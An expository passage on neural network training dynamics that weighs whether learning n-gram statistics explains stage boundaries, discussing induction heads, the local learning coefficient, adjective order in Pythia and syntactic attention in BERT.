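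For natural text, the best evidence that the statistics being learned explain a stage boundary comes from step 900 of the small language model. Hoogland and colleagues placed this boundary using only the LLC, and the model's predictions were closest to bigram frequencies at about the same time. Given the earlier checks on the learning rate, its schedule is unlikely to have caused the boundary.

So far this is only a coincidence, but we could easily test a prediction by calculating the lowest loss that a bigram model can reach on the corpus and comparing it with the network's loss at step 900. An intervention would take more work, because researchers would have to train the same network on text with weaker bigrams and check whether the boundary shifts or disappears.

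### Where it falls short

The boundaries around the induction circuit don't fit the explanation well, because an induction head copies from the context by a rule instead of storing frequencies. Copying works because, once the pair A B has occurred in a text, B is more likely than usual to follow the next A. An induction head can use this regularity even for pairs that never occurred in training, which a table of stored frequencies couldn't do. The regularity involves four tokens, so it could be called a fourth-order statistic, but an explanation broad enough to include such rules would have almost no content, since every regularity in text is a statistic of some order.

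The data do affect whether induction heads form. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small GPT-2 models on natural text and varied the share of passages in which a bigram occurs more than once. With less repetition, the heads developed more slowly and ended up weaker, and when only 30% of passages had a repeated bigram, they didn't form. Repetition had no statistically significant effect on when the heads started to form. But the correlation was −0.64, and with so few settings the experiment could have missed a real effect. Heads that develop more slowly also reach any given score later, which may be why other experiments found that repetitive data made induction heads form sooner.

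The starting point depended strongly on how much text the model processed in each step. If B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is their length in tokens, the heads start to form after about

573,800 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

steps. With sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 steps for a batch of 16 and 780 steps for a batch of 512. The larger batch therefore needs fewer steps but about nine times as many tokens, 407 million compared with 46 million. The formula worked for models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed starting points. It shows that induction heads don't form after a fixed number of examples, even when the text has the same statistics. It is also the kind of prediction Biderman and colleagues warn about, because Aoyama and colleagues fitted the exponents to training runs and did not derive them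 from a mechanism.

The fall in the LLC during stage LM3 is another difficulty. If the model were only adding another table of frequencies, more of its weights should matter and the LLC should rise. Hoogland and colleagues point out that theories of deep linear networks also describe a steady increase in complexity, so the fall is a problem for those theories too. The model may still have learned new statistics during LM3 while simplifying how it stored old ones. LM5 is a gap in the evidence because its main change is still unknown.

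A further objection is that n-gram curves overlap smoothly while stages have definite boundaries. Overlapping processes can produce a boundary, but only if they are quite far apart. Suppose learning bigrams and learning trigrams each add the same amount to the LLC, following an S-shaped curve against the logarithm of the training step, and each goes from 10% to 90% complete while the number of steps grows tenfold. If the midpoints of the two curves are a factor of 10 apart, the LLC's rise slows only to about 69% of its top speed between them. For it to slow to a tenth, the midpoints must be about a factor of 100 apart.

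Pythia's curves are closer together than that. Its loss on trigram text takes only about 4 to 16 times as many steps to level off as its loss on bigram text takes to reach its minimum. With this spacing, n-gram learning alone would probably not produce clear plateaus, although the small language model may be an exception because of its small vocabulary.

### Frequent patterns and useful patterns

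Even when a stage boundary coincides with learning a low-order statistic, the network may not have learned it then because of its low order. If networks favour frequent patterns, as Biderman and colleagues suggest, then nature or the way people collect data must make common patterns easy to describe with low-order statistics. On this reading, a network learns "of the" early because it is common, and would learn an equally common higher-order pattern just as early.

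A related possibility is that networks first learn whatever reduces the loss most, which can differ greatly from what is most frequent. Suppose one word makes up 1 in 100 tokens and raises the probability of a certain next word from 1% to 2%. Another makes up only 1 in 1,000 tokens but raises the probability of the word that usually follows it from 0.01% to 90%. Learning the first pattern reduces the loss by about 0.00006 bits per token of text, while learning the second reduces it by about 0.011 bits, or about 200 times as much, even though the second word occurs a tenth as often.

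Several results from earlier sections suggest that when a network learns a statistic depends more on how useful the statistic is than on its order. Lee and colleagues' network learned three second-order distinctions at different times because some had stronger signals than others. Yüksel and colleagues' transformers learned the strongest group of positions first, whether it was the nearest or the farthest.

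How often a statistic occurs can't by itself explain the results on images. Every photograph has both amplitudes and phases, so they occur equally often, yet Ricci and colleagues found that networks use amplitudes first. The total amount by which learning a statistic would reduce the loss isn't a sufficient explanation either. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that image classifiers relied on a few low-frequency components (slowly varying patterns of brightness), although the many high-frequency components predicted the class better. The networks could learn from the high-frequency components when the low-frequency ones were unavailable.

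That experiment compares frequencies within an image, not orders of statistics, but it illustrates the difference between how much a pattern would eventually reduce the loss and how much a small change in the weights reduces it now. Gradient descent responds only to the immediate reduction, which depends on the pattern's order. Bardone and Goldt's growth rates show that a high-order pattern can greatly reduce the loss eventually and still give almost no signal at the start.

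Compression is one way to combine usefulness with complexity. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) compares a network to someone who must send a dataset as a short message made up of a rule and whatever the rule fails to predict. As in the free-energy formula, a more complex rule is better only with enough data, so the best choice shifts from simple features to complex ones as the dataset grows. On a partly artificial benchmark, networks switched between features in the same order as an ideal compressor.

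For n-grams, this makes order one of several factors in when a statistic is worth learning. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, a full trigram table has 100 times as many free entries as a bigram table, so it takes much more data to be worth learning. But a single common trigram takes few bits to describe and may be worth learning before most of the bigram table. The theory concerns the amount of data, which matches training time only when the network keeps seeing new examples.

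### A dataset to separate order from frequency

Common three-word phrases always contain common two-word phrases, but an artificial language can avoid this overlap by using different symbols for its second-order and third-order patterns.

Suppose each text consists of blocks of three symbols, with two possible symbols in each position. In a pair block, the first symbol is random and the third is a copy of the second. In a triple block, which uses a different pair of symbols, the third is the XOR of the first two. As with the XOR triples in the first section, a network can't learn this rule from pairs. Each rule sometimes fails, and the third symbol is then the opposite of what the rule gives.

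A rule that fails 10% of the time saves 0.531 bits per block, and one that fails 40% of the time saves only 0.029. We can then make one rule more frequent and the other more useful:

| Triple blocks per pair block | Failure rate, triple and pair | Total saving, triple and pair (bits per 11 blocks) | First if order decides | First if frequency decides | First if saving decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
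| 10 | 10% and 10% | 5.31 and 0.53 | Pair | Triple | Triple |
| 10 | 40% and 10% | 0.29 and 0.53 | Pair | Triple | Pair |
| 0.1 | 10% and 40% | 0.53 and 0.29 | Pair | Pair | Triple |

No two of the hypotheses make the same predictions for all three datasets. Several factors probably matter, though, so it would be more informative to measure how much more the triple rule must reduce the loss than the other rule before the network learns it first. If it only has to reduce the loss by about the same amount, order has little effect of its own. Researchers could also add random symbols to each block. Finding two relevant positions among many is harder than finding one, so any effect of order should grow as the blocks get longer.

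### Adjective order in Pythia

English speakers usually say "large wooden box" rather than "wooden large box". In *Black Big Boxes*, Jumelet, Bylinina and colleagues (2024) used this preference to compare a model's learning phases with n-gram counts from its training corpus. They collected 9,396 sentences in which two adjectives describe a noun. For each sentence, they took the log-probability the model gave to the original order and subtracted the log-probability it gave to the swapped order.

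This comparison avoids much of the overlap between unigrams and bigrams. Both versions contain the same words, so a unigram model gives them the same probability. If a network gives one version a higher probability, the difference must come from something beyond word frequency.

The 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model went through three phases. In the first, it had no reliable preference, but its probabilities for single adjectives and adjective pairs quickly came to correlate with their frequencies in the corpus. In the second, it quickly developed a preference, and the preceding sentence began to affect its predictions for single adjectives and pairs. In the third, after about 2,000 steps, its accuracy levelled off, and the preceding sentence began to affect its predictions for whole phrases of two adjectives and a noun.

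Jumelet and colleagues conclude that the phases align closely with the n-gram statistics. The match is less clear for bigrams, because the correlation with adjective-pair frequencies rose before the model could tell the two orders of a pair apart. Much of that early correlation may come from the frequencies of the individual adjectives. The later rise in accuracy is better evidence that the model had learned something specific to pairs.

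Counts from the complete corpus predict the original adjective order well. Choosing the more common of the two adjective pairs gives the right order in 86.8% of cases. The largest Pythia model is right in 88.1% of cases without context and 91.7% with it. Counts for the whole three-word phrase do worse, at 76.7%, because many of the phrases never occur in the corpus.

However, stored pair frequencies can't be the whole explanation. Jumelet and colleagues checked which adjective pairs the models had seen by each checkpoint in the first tenth of training. Accuracy reached about 85% on pairs that a model had not yet seen in either order. It fell later in training, probably because the remaining unseen pairs were harder.

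The models might infer the order from other low-order statistics, such as how often "wooden" occurs next to nouns. But choosing the order by how often the second adjective comes directly before the noun gives the right answer only 60.6% of the time. *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (2026) tested a similar idea in models with 52 to 350 million parameters. The strength of association between a noun and its modifiers, measured by PMI, agreed with the models' preferences in only 52% to 54% of cases. The models have probably learned something about classes of words, such as sizes coming before materials. That knowledge may still come from pairs of words, but not from a table with a separate entry for each pair.

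By the three tests, this case is a partial coincidence. As a possible intervention, Jumelet and colleagues suggest removing every sentence with a double adjective from the training data and testing whether the model still learns adjective order.

### Syntactic attention in BERT

Researchers have moved one stage boundary in BERT's training without changing the data. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT models on books and Wikipedia and measured whether individual attention heads focused on grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. This syntactic attention appeared abruptly, along with a steep drop in the loss. Soon afterwards, the models began to improve rapidly on BLiMP, the test of grammatical sentence pairs.

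To find out whether the second change depended on the first, Chen and colleagues added a penalty to the loss for attention between grammatically connected words. A model trained with this penalty throughout showed neither abrupt change. After 100,000 steps, it scored 67% on BLiMP and had a loss of 2.02, compared with 74% and 1.77 for a normally trained model. Its BLiMP score was still well above chance, so it had learned some grammar in another way.

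Comparing trained models would not have revealed this, because across 25 BERT models that differed only in their random seeds, the strength of syntactic attention did not correlate with BLiMP scores. The penalty may also have affected something closely related to syntactic attention, but the experiment is still much stronger evidence than two changes happening at the same time.

The model with the penalty also had an earlier drop in its loss, at around step 6,000. To see what it was learning, Chen and colleagues took short passages of different lengths, hid one token in each and measured the probability the models assigned to it. In normal training, predictions improved for all lengths at about the same time, though the checkpoints were too far apart to show whether some lengths improved slightly before others. With the penalty, predictions improved first for the longest passages and then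 for shorter and shorter ones.

This reverses the usual progression from short to long contexts, even though the training text was the same. It doesn't necessarily reverse the progression from low to high order. Chen and colleagues believe the model was using distant words while mostly ignoring their arrangement. A model can do this by adding up separate contributions from many words, which requires only long-range second-order statistics. The penalty may also favour distant words, because grammatically connected words are often close together.

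Removing the penalty after 3,000 steps gave a slightly lower loss at step 100,000 than normal training, but the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Models did worst if the penalty ended during the early drop, and if it lasted longer, they no longer developed the usual burst of syntactic attention. The data made both ways of learning possible, but which one the model used depended on the other terms in the loss and when they applied.

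### Data statistics and the loss landscape

Explanations based on the loss landscape are closely linked to those based on data statistics. The loss at any setting of the weights is an average over the data, so changing the data's statistics changes the landscape. The free-energy formula also combines the two kinds of explanation, because the time at which a Bayesian learner would switch to the bigram solution depends on how much that solution lowers the loss and on its LLC.

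Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, make the link more precise by breaking down the frequencies of token sequences into patterns of different strengths, called modes. For neighbouring letters in the two-letter chain, a standard decomposition gives two modes. One is the product of the letter frequencies, with strength 1, and the other is the tendency of letters to repeat, with strength 0.6. Removing the weakest modes from a real corpus leaves a simplified version of its distribution.

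Chen and Murfet prove, under certain assumptions, that LLC estimates barely respond to modes below a threshold. An estimate therefore describes the loss landscape for a simplified data distribution that leaves those modes out, and the settings of the random walk determine how much detail it includes. This may also explain why the estimates are stable at checkpoints that aren't minima of the true loss, since those checkpoints could still be close to minima of the loss on the simplified distribution.

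If so, a model could learn thousands of weak patterns without any visible change in the LLC. This might explain LM5, though nobody has tested it. The threshold depends on the strength of a mode and not directly on its order, so a strong trigram pattern could affect the LLC more than a weak bigram one. The LLC may therefore be better at detecting when a network learns strong patterns than when it moves from one order to the next.

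For the bigram boundary, it seems reasonable to treat the two explanations as descriptions of one process at two levels. The bigram score measures what the model has learned, and the LLC measures how tightly the solution constrains the weights. The two explanations differ at other boundaries. In the later stages of the regression transformer, the LLC fell as many weights shrank to zero, but researchers found no new statistic that the model learned at the time. The LLC therefore detected a change that we have no way to predict from the data's statistics.

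Researchers could test whether the landscape causes the bigram boundary by keeping the data fixed and changing the architecture so that the bigram solution has a higher or lower LLC. If the boundary moved as the free-energy formula predicts, the landscape would explain something that the data's statistics alone don't. Changing the architecture would probably also affect how quickly gradient descent learns, so they would have to control for learning speed.

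Neither explanation takes the training procedure into account. In experiments by Aoyama and colleagues, changing the batch size affected when induction heads started to form, even though the text and the loss landscape stayed the same.
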